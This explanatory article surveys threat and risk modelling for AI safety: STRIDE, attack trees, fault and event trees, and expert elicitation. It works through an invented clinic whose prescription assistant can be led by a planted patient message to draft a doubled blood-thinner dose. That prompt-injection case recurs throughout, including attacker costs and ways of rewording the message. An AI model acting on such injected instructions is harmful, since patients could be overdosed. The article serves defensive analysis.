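# Threat Models and Risk Models in AI Safety

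## Hazards, threats, harms and risks

A threat model describes how someone could attack a system and what the defender could lose. A risk model describes how things could go wrong, by attack or by accident, and estimates how likely and how serious each outcome is. The term "threat model" comes from computer security, and "risk model" from safety engineering and insurance. AI safety has adopted both terms. Researchers in the field describe scenarios such as a criminal getting help from a chatbot with a cyberattack, or an AI system pursuing an aim that its developers never intended. Some of them call such a scenario a threat model even when it contains no attacker. Developers use the scenarios to decide what to test and which protections to build.

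The terms "threat model" and "risk model" both depend on the more basic terms "harm", "hazard", "threat" and "risk". Engineers defined most of these long before anyone applied them to AI, but their definitions differ in ways that an example helps to show.

### A clinic with an AI assistant

Suppose a clinic installs an AI assistant to handle repeat prescriptions. Patients write in through the clinic's website. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The assistant reads each message together with the patient's record and drafts a renewal that lists the drug, the dose and the number of tablets. A clinician approves, corrects or rejects the draft, and a pharmacist fills the prescription.

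A patient takes a blood thinner. Too much of it can make her bleed, and too little can let a clot form. Her doctor halved her dose last month, but a clerk forgot to change it in one part of her record.

### Harm and hazard

The plainest definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For AI, the definition must also include damage to society, since forged news reports before an election may damage society without injuring anyone.

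A hazard is a potential source of harm. The old dose in the record is a hazard, even though nobody left it there on purpose, and it could stay there for years without hurting anyone. ISO/IEC use two more terms for the steps between hazard and harm. A hazardous situation is one in which the hazard can reach someone, as when the patient asks for a renewal and the assistant drafts it from the wrong part of the record. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, as when the clinician, near the end of a long list, approves the draft. Harm may still not occur, because the pharmacist may query the dose or the patient may notice that the tablets look different.

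### Threat, vulnerability, asset and safeguard

Suppose someone who has the patient's password sends a message in her name. They write an ordinary request for tablets, then tell the assistant that the clinic has doubled the patient's dose and instruct it to draft accordingly. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. Security specialists call this trick prompt injection. It is a threat in the narrow sense, a possible harmful act by an adversary.

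Security standards often use *threat* more broadly. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, including hostile attacks, human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters. In one of the guide's examples, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Under this definition, the clerk's lapse could count as a threat too. The *threat* entry in NIST's online glossary collects more than twenty definitions from government publications, most of which begin with "any circumstance or event". One defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is close to what most people would call risk.

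*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) reserves "threat" for security but allows that a threat can count as a kind of hazard. This seems sensible, since a planted message is also a source of harm. It differs from the clerk's lapse because an adversary adapts, which NIST calls threat shifting. If the clinic blocks messages that mention a change of dose, the attacker can reword the line, hide it in an attached photograph, wait for the holidays, or move on to a clinic with weaker checks. An old dose in a record does not adapt, and correcting it removes the hazard.

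The difference also affects how an analyst judges likelihood. Under NIST's guide, the analyst considers the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target for an attack, and historical evidence and other data for errors and breakdowns. A clinic can collect such data by counting its own mistakes.

An attacker needs a weakness to exploit, which security specialists call a vulnerability. The assistant has one if it cannot reliably separate a patient's text from the clinic's instructions. NIST also looks for vulnerabilities in the way an organisation works, so the clinic has another if it expects one clinician to approve hundreds of drafts in a morning. The planted line does damage only if the clinician also lets the draft through. Because weaknesses can combine like this, NIST finds it more useful to analyse them together than to study each alone. Specialists' methods for this work include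 STRIDE, a checklist of types of attack, and attack trees, which chart the routes to an attacker's goal.

An asset is anything an organisation values and may want to protect. The clinic's assets include its patient records, its staff, the assistant and its reputation. The patient is not an asset in the ordinary sense, so NIST's definition of a threat lists individuals separately from an organisation's assets.

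A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as the clinician's approval or the pharmacist's check. ISO/IEC call safeguards risk reduction measures and rank them, with safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The clinic could follow that order by barring the assistant from drafting blood thinner renewals. Failing that, it could add a check that stops any draft whose dose differs from the last one a doctor set, and only then rely on a warning on the clinician's screen. Safe design comes first because a design feature tends to keep working, while guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions.

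### Two definitions of risk

A hazard exists whether it hurts a patient every week or never, while risk also depends on how likely the harm is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small aboard the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They express risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. Awareness alone counts as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. The same is true of a clinician who knows that the records contain old doses.

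ISO/IEC defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the clinic, these factors correspond to how often patients with a changed dose request a renewal, how often a wrong draft gets past the clinician, and how often the pharmacist or the patient catches the error in time.

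Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power, build their definition on three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the clinic, before anyone attaches numbers, the list might begin like this:

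| What can go wrong | What bears on its likelihood | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant copies an old dose and the clinician approves it | How often doses change; how closely the clinician reads | The patient takes twice her dose and may bleed |
| Someone plants a message that doubles the dose | Whether anyone wants to do it, is able to, and picks this clinic | The same overdose |
| The assistant overlooks a request | How often requests go astray | The patient runs out of tablets and may have a clot |
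| Something nobody has thought of | Experience with this and similar systems | Unknown |

The two definitions have the same components, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) draw on both to define AI risk in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They decide against the definition in ISO 31000, another international standard, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can be good or bad. Their main reason is that ISO 31000 deals with risk to an organisation, whereas advanced AI may also harm people outside the company that develops it.

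Analysts disagree about how to combine probability and severity. ISO/IEC's wording leaves the method open, and many analysts multiply the two. Khlaaf, for example, scores each hazard by the product of its probability and its severity. Kaplan and Garrick think "probability times consequence" is misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person give the same product, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick instead use a curve. The analyst orders the scenarios by damage and then works out, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. A single score is easier to rank, which matters to a busy clinic, but it hides whether the danger lies in frequent small errors or in a rare disaster.

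The last row of the table also comes from Kaplan and Garrick. Critics of a well-known study of reactor safety had argued that no analysis deserves trust because no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is never complete and added a category for everything left out. They then proposed estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is that no unlisted scenario has happened yet. They can do this because they define probability as a degree of belief, which an analyst may hold about an event with no precedent. The absence of surprises provides some evidence about a type of reactor that has operated for decades, but little about an assistant that went live in the spring.

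### Assessing a risk and managing it

Risk assessment identifies risks and estimates how large they are. Risk management also includes the decisions made before and after assessment. Khlaaf notes that people often confuse the two. NIST divides risk management into four activities. An organisation frames its risks by settling its assumptions and how much risk it will tolerate, assesses the risks, responds to them, and monitors whether the response works. The clinic's managers might begin by agreeing that they will accept late renewals more readily than wrong doses. A small team would then list the scenarios and judge each one. The managers might respond by no longer letting the assistant handle blood thinners, and they would count corrected drafts each month to check whether the remaining arrangements work.

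The end point of risk assessment is partly a matter of convention. ISO/IEC include risk evaluation, the step of judging whether the risk exceeds a tolerable level. In the risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product safety regulator, evaluation comes after assessment and combines its results with policy considerations such as public concern. Either way, someone has to make a judgement that measurement can't provide. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to the current values of society and define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. Kaplan and Garrick go further and argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. If the clinic switches off the assistant, it eliminates the assistant's drafting errors, but patients may wait longer for their tablets, and some may run out.

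### Safety and security

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) found in *The SEMA referential framework* that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably from one context to another. A useful rule is that safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from the world. Khlaaf uses this distinction to criticise threat modelling as a tool for safety. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for the two ideas, takes the same rule from Bloomfield and Rushby, with the caution that it is not a complete definition.

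*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead uses intent, defining safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. The two rules often give the same result. The old dose in the record is a safety problem under both, since nobody meant any harm and the danger runs from the clinic's system to the patient. The rules give different results when a flood destroys the clinic's server. By direction, that is a security problem because something in the world has damaged the system, but by intent it is a safety problem because nobody meant to cause the damage.

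The planted message shows why the direction rule is more useful for AI. When the line in the message changes the draft, the outside world has interfered with the system, which is a security failure. When the clinician approves the draft and the patient takes a double dose, the system has harmed someone in the world, which is a safety failure. Under the rule of intent, the whole chain of events would count as a security failure, unless it turned out that the patient had innocently pasted the line from a web page. Her injury and the weakness that allowed it would be the same in either case.

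*Not All Anquan Is the Same* points out that a safety mechanism can also give attackers a new means of attack. If the clinic sets the assistant to stop all drafting after several odd doses in a row, a prankster can send several odd requests and leave every patient waiting.

Like a clinic, a company that builds AI systems cannot install every safeguard at once, so it needs to analyze what could go wrong before choosing among them. What kind of analysis should guide the choice of safeguards for AI, and what should it be called?

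## Threat models in computer security

Threat modelling is one of the methods software companies developed for choosing among safeguards, long before they sold AI systems. An early version appears in *The threats to our products*, a memo in which two Microsoft engineers, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), passed on a company task force's recommendation that every product team look for security threats during the design phase. The public could not read the memo for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

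Adam Shostack, who spent nearly ten years at Microsoft and led the design of its threat modelling tool, later reduced the work to four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, compares them to a carpenter's habit of measuring twice before cutting, since a flaw costs less to fix on a drawing than in finished software. Each question corresponds to a step:

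1. *What are we working on?* The team draws the system and marks where trust changes.
2. *What can go wrong?* The team lists the threats to each part.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* The team chooses a response to each threat.
4. *Did we do a good job?* The team checks the result.

### Drawing the system

Many teams sketch the system on a whiteboard and then turn the sketch into a data flow diagram, a chart that software engineers have used since the 1970s. It has symbols for outside people and systems, processes that work on data, stores that hold it, and the flows between them. Threat modellers later added the trust boundary, a line that data crosses when it moves between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

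The clinic's diagram would show a patient sending a message to the website, which passes it to the assistant. The assistant also reads the patient's record and writes a draft, which goes to the clinician and, after approval, to the pharmacist. A trust boundary runs between the patient and the website, because anyone with a patient's password can write there. If another company hosts the language model, a boundary also runs between that company and the clinic. There should be another inside the assistant, between the patient's text and the clinic's instructions. The team can draw this boundary on the diagram, but nothing in the system enforces it, because the model receives the text and the instructions as a single stream.

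A team has to decide how much of the system to include in the drawing. Shostack deliberately wrote "working on" rather than "building", because a team that analyses everything it has ever built will keep reopening old decisions, and changes to finished software are expensive. On that advice, the clinic would study the new assistant but not the record system. However, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article for software developers, notes that threats often appear only when someone joins two systems, because the join breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. A team can protect every component separately and still be unable to prove that the whole system is secure.

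Shostack acknowledges this worry but argues that the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings the team can act on. That is fair for a large company where separate teams own separate parts. But the clinic is small, and keeping its records untidy was safe only while a human read them. Now that the assistant reads them, the record system belongs in the diagram.

### STRIDE

A team can find out what can go wrong by talking it through, and Shostack thinks that people with no security training can do this usefully. Many teams also use a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced in their memo. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have.

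| Threat | Property it violates | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **S**poofing: pretending to be someone else | Authenticity | Someone signs in with a patient's password and writes in her name |
| **T**ampering: changing data without permission | Integrity | A planted line changes the dose in the draft |
| **R**epudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A clinician denies having approved a draft, and the clinic kept no log |
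| **I**nformation disclosure: showing data to someone who should not see it | Confidentiality | The assistant includes details from another patient's record |
| **D**enial of service: making the system unavailable | Availability | A flood of false requests delays everyone's tablets |
| **E**levation of privilege: doing what only someone with more authority may do | Authorisation | Text from a patient sets a dose, which only a doctor may do |

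The same planted message accounts for three of the rows. This overlap is harmless because the categories exist to help a team notice threats, and the team needs to notice the message under only one of them. Considering it under each category can also lead the team to different safeguards. For spoofing, the team might require a stronger sign-in, perhaps with a code sent to the patient's phone. For tampering, it might compare the draft with the last dose a doctor set, and for elevation of privilege, it might remove the assistant's ability to change doses. The clerk's old dose is not in the table because it didn't result from an attack.

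Microsoft's engineers found it more practical to apply the checklist to each element of the diagram than to the system as a whole. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, calls this "STRIDE per element" and describes it as usable by non-experts. The threats to consider depend on the kind of element. In the usual version, a process is open to all six, while a data flow is open only to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) served as a teaching aid for this step, because many of the developers and testers doing it were new to security vocabulary.

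In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), a consultant who had spent about nine months building threat models with the company's customers reports that he found insecure design in every engagement. This is good evidence that threat modeling finds real flaws, but weaker evidence for STRIDE in particular, because he had no comparison group and a careful reviewer with a different checklist might have found the same flaws.

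### Choosing responses and checking the work

The team then decides what to do about each threat. Under the consultant's rule, the team must mitigate every threat that applies to an element, and the kind of threat indicates the kind of remedy. Information disclosure, for example, calls for access controls or encryption. Shostack also lets a team eliminate a risk, accept it or transfer it to someone else, which is why he does not ask how to *fix* the problem.

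The clinic could mitigate the flood of false requests by limiting how many each account may send. It could eliminate the danger of instructions hidden in photographs by not accepting photographs. It might accept that a patient will occasionally see a slow website, and transfer part of the cost of a data breach to an insurer. Shostack gives the example of a company that considers collecting pictures of customers' identity documents at sign-up, but decides it does not need them after seeing what it would take to protect them.

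Teams also need to prioritize a long list of threats, and some score each entry with schemes such as DREAD or CVSS. Shostack recommends that the team record the resulting repairs as ordinary work for later. He argues that nobody counts the time spent fixing bugs as part of testing, and that threat modelling gets an undeserved reputation for slowness when managers count the time for every repair as part of it.

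The last question began as a mechanical check of whether the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats, filed reports and fixed the problems. Shostack now also asks whether the people involved would do it again and would recommend it to colleagues. Over a longer period, he would look for fewer or less severe findings from incident reports and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, Shostack and fourteen other practitioners change the question to whether the job was "good enough". That wording helps beginners, who might otherwise never finish, but Shostack cautions that nobody can easily tell how good is good enough. The clinic could at least send its own assistant a set of planted messages every month and count how many change a draft.

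### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a broad list of threats but gives little detail on how an attacker would carry one out. Analysts can show this with an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a burglar who wants to open a safe. The goal is at the top of the tree, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. The burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or interfere with its installation so that it opens easily later. These options sit under an OR node because any one of them is enough. Other steps sit under an AND node because the burglar needs all of them. To overhear the combination, for example, he has to listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud.

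A small tree for the clinic might look like this, with invented costs for the attacker:

- **Goal: a draft with a doubled dose reaches the clinician** (OR)
  - **Change the dose in the record** (OR)
    - Bribe a member of staff: £5,000
    - Break into the record system: £20,000
  - **Plant an instruction in a message** (AND)
    - Get into the patient's account: £200
    - Find wording that the assistant acts on: £400

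An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Changing the record therefore costs £5,000 and planting an instruction costs £600, so the cheapest attack on the clinic costs £600. Suppose the clinic installs the check that compares each draft with the recorded dose. An attacker who plants an instruction must then also change the recorded dose, which raises the cost of that attack to £5,600. The cheapest attack is now the bribe, at £5,000. Spending more on message filters would not raise that minimum, but alerting the doctor whenever a recorded dose changes might.

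Schneier gives a similar example using the safe. If the owner pays the person who knows the combination more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000 instead of $20,000, the cost of the cheapest attack without special equipment rises only to $60,000, because the burglar can use threats instead. He sees the same problem in PGP, a program for encrypting email, whose users worried about whether to choose a key of 1,024 or 2,048 bits. He compares lengthening the key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping that the enemy runs into it, since an attacker would more likely use a hidden program to record the password as the user typed it.

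An attack tree includes only the attacks that the analyst thinks of, so Schneier recommends asking someone else to add branches, possibly over several months. He also recommends updating the costs as attacks become easier. The analyst also has to consider what a particular attacker can afford and is willing to do. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison. Bored graduate students usually will not bribe anyone, so an analyst who worries only about them can ignore the bribery branch.

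### A threat model as an assumption about the attacker

In cryptography, and in research on attacks against machine learning, a "threat model" is often only a stated assumption about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It need not include a diagram or a list of threats. Its purpose is to give a claim of security a definite meaning. Schneier says more generally that "security" means little until someone has answered the question "Secure from whom?"

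The one-time pad, an old method of encryption, shows how much security depends on what the attacker can do. The sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. An eavesdropper who intercepts the result learns only the message's length, even with unlimited computing power. But the pad does not protect against an attacker who can change the message in transit. If she knows that a certain character is a 1, she can turn it into a 9 without knowing the key, and the recipient will not notice.

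Modern cryptographers write such assumptions into the definition of security itself. In one common definition, the attacker may submit any messages she likes and receive the encrypted versions. She then submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. The cipher is secure in this sense if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

|Pr(correct guess) − ½| is negligible,

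so that she does no better than someone tossing a coin. A stricter definition also lets her ask for decryptions of other texts, and some ciphers that are secure without that extra power fail with it. Cryptographers normally assume as well that the attacker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key, since designs tend to leak.

Research on machine learning follows the same practice. An attacker may alter a photograph slightly so that an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, gets it wrong. A typical claim of robustness for a classifier *f* and a picture *x* reads:

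f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The claim is that the model's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. A model that meets this condition can still be fooled by a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by much more than ε. Researchers also state whether the attacker knows about the defence, and whether she can inspect the model's inner workings (a "white-box" attack) or only send it inputs and see the outputs (a "black-box" attack).

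Suppose a vendor tells the clinic that its filter stops 99% of planted instructions. If the vendor tested the filter on a fixed set of known attacks, the figure applies to attackers who copy known attacks. It may not hold for someone who rewords a message until one version gets through, and it does not apply to a staff member who can edit the record. A defender can make almost any product look secure by assuming a weak attacker, so a buyer should check what attacker was assumed before relying on the percentage.

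### Whether a threat needs an adversary

This narrow sense of "threat model" requires an attacker, because without one there is nothing to make assumptions about. Broader security guidance does not always require one. NIST's broad definition of a threat includes the clerk's lapse, and its guide to risk assessments classifies the sources of threats as adversarial, accidental, structural (failures of equipment or software) or environmental (such as floods and power cuts). The guide rates the last three types by how much of the organisation they would affect, because they involve no intent to harm that could be rated.

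NIST's online glossary defines threat modelling much more narrowly, as "a form of risk assessment" that models aspects of the "attack and defense sides" of something such as a system or a piece of data. The definition comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which, according to the glossary, also uses the broad definition of a threat. Read literally, that publication counts a flood as a threat but leaves no obvious place for it in threat modelling, because a flood has no attack side. NIST warns readers not to treat the glossary's entries as official or preferred definitions, since they are gathered from many documents, so citing one does little to settle the argument.

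Practitioners also use these terms differently. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* associates threat modelling with malicious actors and defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, but notes that some specialists use the word to mean the attacker. The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns, without mentioning an attacker. It recommends the practice to anyone who cares about a system's "privacy, safety, and security" and advises against focusing too much on adversaries.

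Shostack chose the words "What can go wrong?" partly because technical staff get caught up in arguing over what counts as a threat. The clerk's lapse is a good answer to his question whether or not anyone calls it a threat. But someone still has to think of the lapse, and a team that goes straight to a list of attacks may miss it.

### Threat modelling for AI products

Microsoft now recommends a version of threat modelling that covers attacks and accidents together. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes threat modelling as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks, and gives three reasons why AI products need a different approach from ordinary software. First, the same input can produce different outputs, so a team has to consider a range of behaviour. Second, models tend to follow instructions, including those an attacker has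 inserted into the material they process. Third, a system that can use tools and store memories can spread one failure to many other places.

These differences change the diagram, which might ordinarily show the assistant as a single box. Microsoft would have the team trace how the system assembles its prompt, the full text that the model receives, from instructions, stored context and outside data. It treats that assembly as a separate security boundary. For the clinic, the team would note which parts of the patient's record go into the prompt, whether old messages are included, and who could have written each of them.

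Microsoft also expands the list of things to protect beyond data and passwords to include users' safety and their trust in what the system tells them. It asks teams to decide early what the system must never do, whatever the benefit. It also asks them to consider people who overestimate what the system can do, use its answers for purposes its designers never planned, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. A tired clinician who approves an outdated dose is an example of the last group. Microsoft calls this accidental misuse and includes it in threat modelling, even though there is no attacker.

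Microsoft also rejects ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood. It argues that impact should decide which risks get attention, and likelihood should decide the form of the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and perhaps human review for rare, severe ones. Its reason is that rare failures become frequent when a product is widely used. A failure that occurs once in a million drafts would affect a clinic that produces 500 drafts a day about once in five and a half years, but if ten thousand such clinics used the same product, it would happen five times a day. This is a strong objection to using the chance of failure in a single interaction, but a weaker one to multiplication itself, because an analyst who counted the expected failures across all the clinics would also see the problem.

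Microsoft favours safeguards built into the design. A team can keep instructions apart from outside text, label that text as untrusted, give the system access only to the tools it needs, and require human approval for actions that nobody can undo. These measures are meant to limit the damage when the model misunderstands. Traditional threat modelling also accepts some remaining risk, although Microsoft describes it as assuming that teams can mitigate risks completely. Microsoft's own earlier article for developers told them to continue until they were "comfortable with any remaining threats", and Shostack lists acceptance among the ordinary responses to a threat. AI developers may have to accept more remaining risk than other developers do.

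Some failures will get through, so Microsoft wants teams to plan for detecting them. The system should log prompts and context, and flag outputs that untrusted data has influenced. If a patient reports that her tablets look wrong, the clinic could then trace whether the dose in the draft came from a planted message, the old entry in her record or a mistake by the model.

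## Risk models: scenarios joined to estimates

A threat modelling session would give the clinic a list of things that could go wrong and a response to each. The managers could not tell from the list whether planted messages would injure more patients than outdated doses in the records. To compare the two, someone has to estimate how often each chain of events would lead to harm and how severe that harm would be.

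Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage the risks of AI, divide this work into two halves. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm. Risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. (They count threat modelling as the kind of risk modelling that deals with adversaries.)

A full scenario, in their sense, names the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. "A patient gets the wrong dose" is too short to qualify. For the clinic's old dose, the team must write out the whole chain, from the clerk's lapse, past the clinician and the pharmacist, to the patient's bleeding.

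Estimates mean little without such a chain. AI developers often measure what a model can do on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and treat the score as a measure of risk. But a high score at finding software flaws doesn't show who would use the model, against whom, or what defences they would meet. Touzet and colleagues regard the score as an input to a risk model rather than its output. If the vendor tells the clinic that the assistant gets 99.8% of doses right, nobody can estimate how many patients will be injured without knowing how many drafts the assistant writes and who checks them.

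Managers who have scenarios without estimates cannot weigh one danger against another or against the cost of a safeguard, and regulators have nothing to set a limit on. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Rougher estimates can also be useful. The British government's National Risk Register places dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a single grid, using categories of likelihood and impact.

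### Four ways to build a scenario

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. It has the same structure as Schneier's attack trees, but with the event to avoid at the top instead of the attacker's goal. Under "a patient receives the wrong dose", an AND gate would join a wrong dose in the draft, approval by the clinician and approval by the pharmacist. Below the wrong dose in the draft, an OR gate would join its possible sources: an old entry, a planted instruction or a mistake by the model. The tree shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the event. Each tree covers only one event, so this one would leave out the patient who has a clot because the assistant overlooked her request. Murray and colleagues point out that fault trees are also poorly suited to feedback and to causes that several branches share.

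An event tree runs the other way. It starts from one event, such as a wrong dose in a draft, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Each path leads to a possible outcome, from a corrected draft to a dead patient. Because every branch is a yes or a no, the tree cannot represent partial success, such as when a clinician corrects the dose but leaves the number of tablets unchanged. It also does not show why a safeguard fails.

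A bow-tie diagram joins the two. The critical event sits in the middle, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. The analyst marks safeguards on the lines, with those meant to prevent the event on the left and those meant to limit the damage on the right. For the clinic, the critical event might be "the clinician approves a wrong dose". The check against the last dose a doctor set would go on the left, and the pharmacist on the right. The diagram's main attraction is that a whole team can read it on one page. But marking safeguards separately can make them look independent when the same staff shortage weakens all of them.

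STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the system's control loops rather than from a failure. In each loop, a controller acts on something and receives feedback about it, and the analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The clinician is a controller who approves drafts and whose feedback is what the screen shows. Approving a draft is unsafe if the dose has changed and the screen does not show the change. In this case, the patient receives twice her dose even though the assistant copied the record faithfully, the screen worked as designed and the clinician read every word. A fault tree built from broken parts could easily miss this. STPA produces a list of unsafe actions and the circumstances that lead to them, but no likelihoods, so the clinic would need another method to judge how much each one matters.

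Some AI developers instead write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues think that a risk model can supply evidence for a safety case but that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support their claim, and a convincing argument may hide ways the system could fail that nobody examined.

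### Two event chains at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's team draws one event tree for the old dose and another for the planted message, and in each follows the branch where every safeguard fails. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 drafts a year | 10 attempts a year |
| The draft contains a wrong dose | 0.2%, leaving 200 | 50%, leaving 5 |
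| The clinician misses it | 10%, leaving 20 | 40%, leaving 2 |
| The pharmacist misses it | 25%, leaving 5 | 25%, leaving 0.5 |
| The patient suffers serious harm | 20%, leaving 1 | 20%, leaving 0.1 |

On average, the accident seriously harms one patient a year and the attack one patient every ten years. The accident causes more harm because there are many more ordinary drafts than attacks, even though an attack has a 1% chance of causing serious harm and an ordinary draft has a chance of one in 100,000. The clinician misses more of the planted doses than the old ones because an attacker can supply a plausible reason for the change, such as a recent hospital stay, while an old dose appears without an explanation.

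The clinic could replace some of these invented numbers with measurements. It could review a sample of drafts to find the error rate, and add known errors to the clinician's list to see how many the clinician misses. It has no comparable way to find out how many people will try to plant a message next year.

### Estimating without data

When records are missing, analysts ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. But experts are prone to the same biases as everyone else. They tend to overestimate the chance of whatever they can easily bring to mind, so a security specialist who read about a hospital break-in last week may overestimate the chance of one at the clinic.

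Structured elicitation is meant to limit such errors. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them, the experts revise their figures privately, and the analyst combines the revised figures. For every question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The analyst can then distinguish an expert who is 90% sure of a range from one who is 60% sure of the same range.

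The team also tested whether an expert reviewer would accept their numbers uncritically. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasoning behind them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three planted errors, and it doesn't show that he would have noticed an honest mistake that everyone in his field shares.

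A Monte Carlo simulation shows how the experts' uncertainty affects the result. Suppose the clinic's experts put the clinician's miss rate between 5% and 20% and the pharmacist's between 10% and 40%. With everything else unchanged, the accident could harm between 0.2 and 3.2 patients a year. A computer picks a random value for each step, favoring likelier values, then multiplies them and records the answer. After thousands of rounds, the analyst can see how often the total exceeds one patient a year, or two, though these frequencies are only as reliable as the ranges the experts supplied.

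Working with ranges can also change the central estimate. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where *a* is the minimum, *m* the most likely value and *b* the maximum. If the clinic's experts think ten attempts a year most likely, but would not rule out two or sixty, the mean is (2 + 40 + 60) / 6 = 17. The attack then harms 0.17 patients a year, not 0.1, although the best guess has not moved. Best guesses leave out the long tail of bad years, so an analyst who multiplies them will often end up too low.

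### When one step depends on another

The clinic's table applies the same 25% to the pharmacist whatever happened earlier. The correct rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. The figure the clinic needs is therefore the share of wrong doses the pharmacist misses among those the clinician has already missed. This may well be higher than the share among all wrong doses, because the obvious errors seldom get as far as the pharmacist.

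A shared cause has a similar effect. Suppose half the wrong doses arise on quiet days, when the clinician misses 2% of them and the pharmacist 5%. The other half arise on busy days, when the clinician misses 18% and the pharmacist 45%. The averages are still 10% and 25%, as in the table, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 2.5% for the share of wrong doses that get past both. The true share is half of 2% × 5% plus half of 18% × 45%, or 4.1%. Even though every figure in its table was right, the clinic would expect one serious harm a year from the accident and have about 1.6.

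Analysts can represent such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for an event or a quantity and each arrow for a direct influence. The clinic would draw a point for "busy day" with arrows to both the clinician and the pharmacist, and write down how likely each person is to miss an error on each kind of day. The network then gives the right total. If the clinic learns that a wrong dose got past both people, it can also use the network and Bayes' theorem to work out the chance that the day was busy. That chance is almost 99%, which suggests that the managers should look at the rota before they retrain anyone. Where analysts know that two quantities move together but not why, they can use a copula, a function that describes the link without specifying a cause.

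Murray and colleagues build their own models as Bayesian networks, but with few dependencies between variables. Experts estimate each step of an attack as if the previous step had succeeded, and the model doesn't link an attack's chance of success to the number of people who try it. They acknowledge that easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. At the clinic, ten attempts a year might become hundreds once attackers learned that planted messages work.

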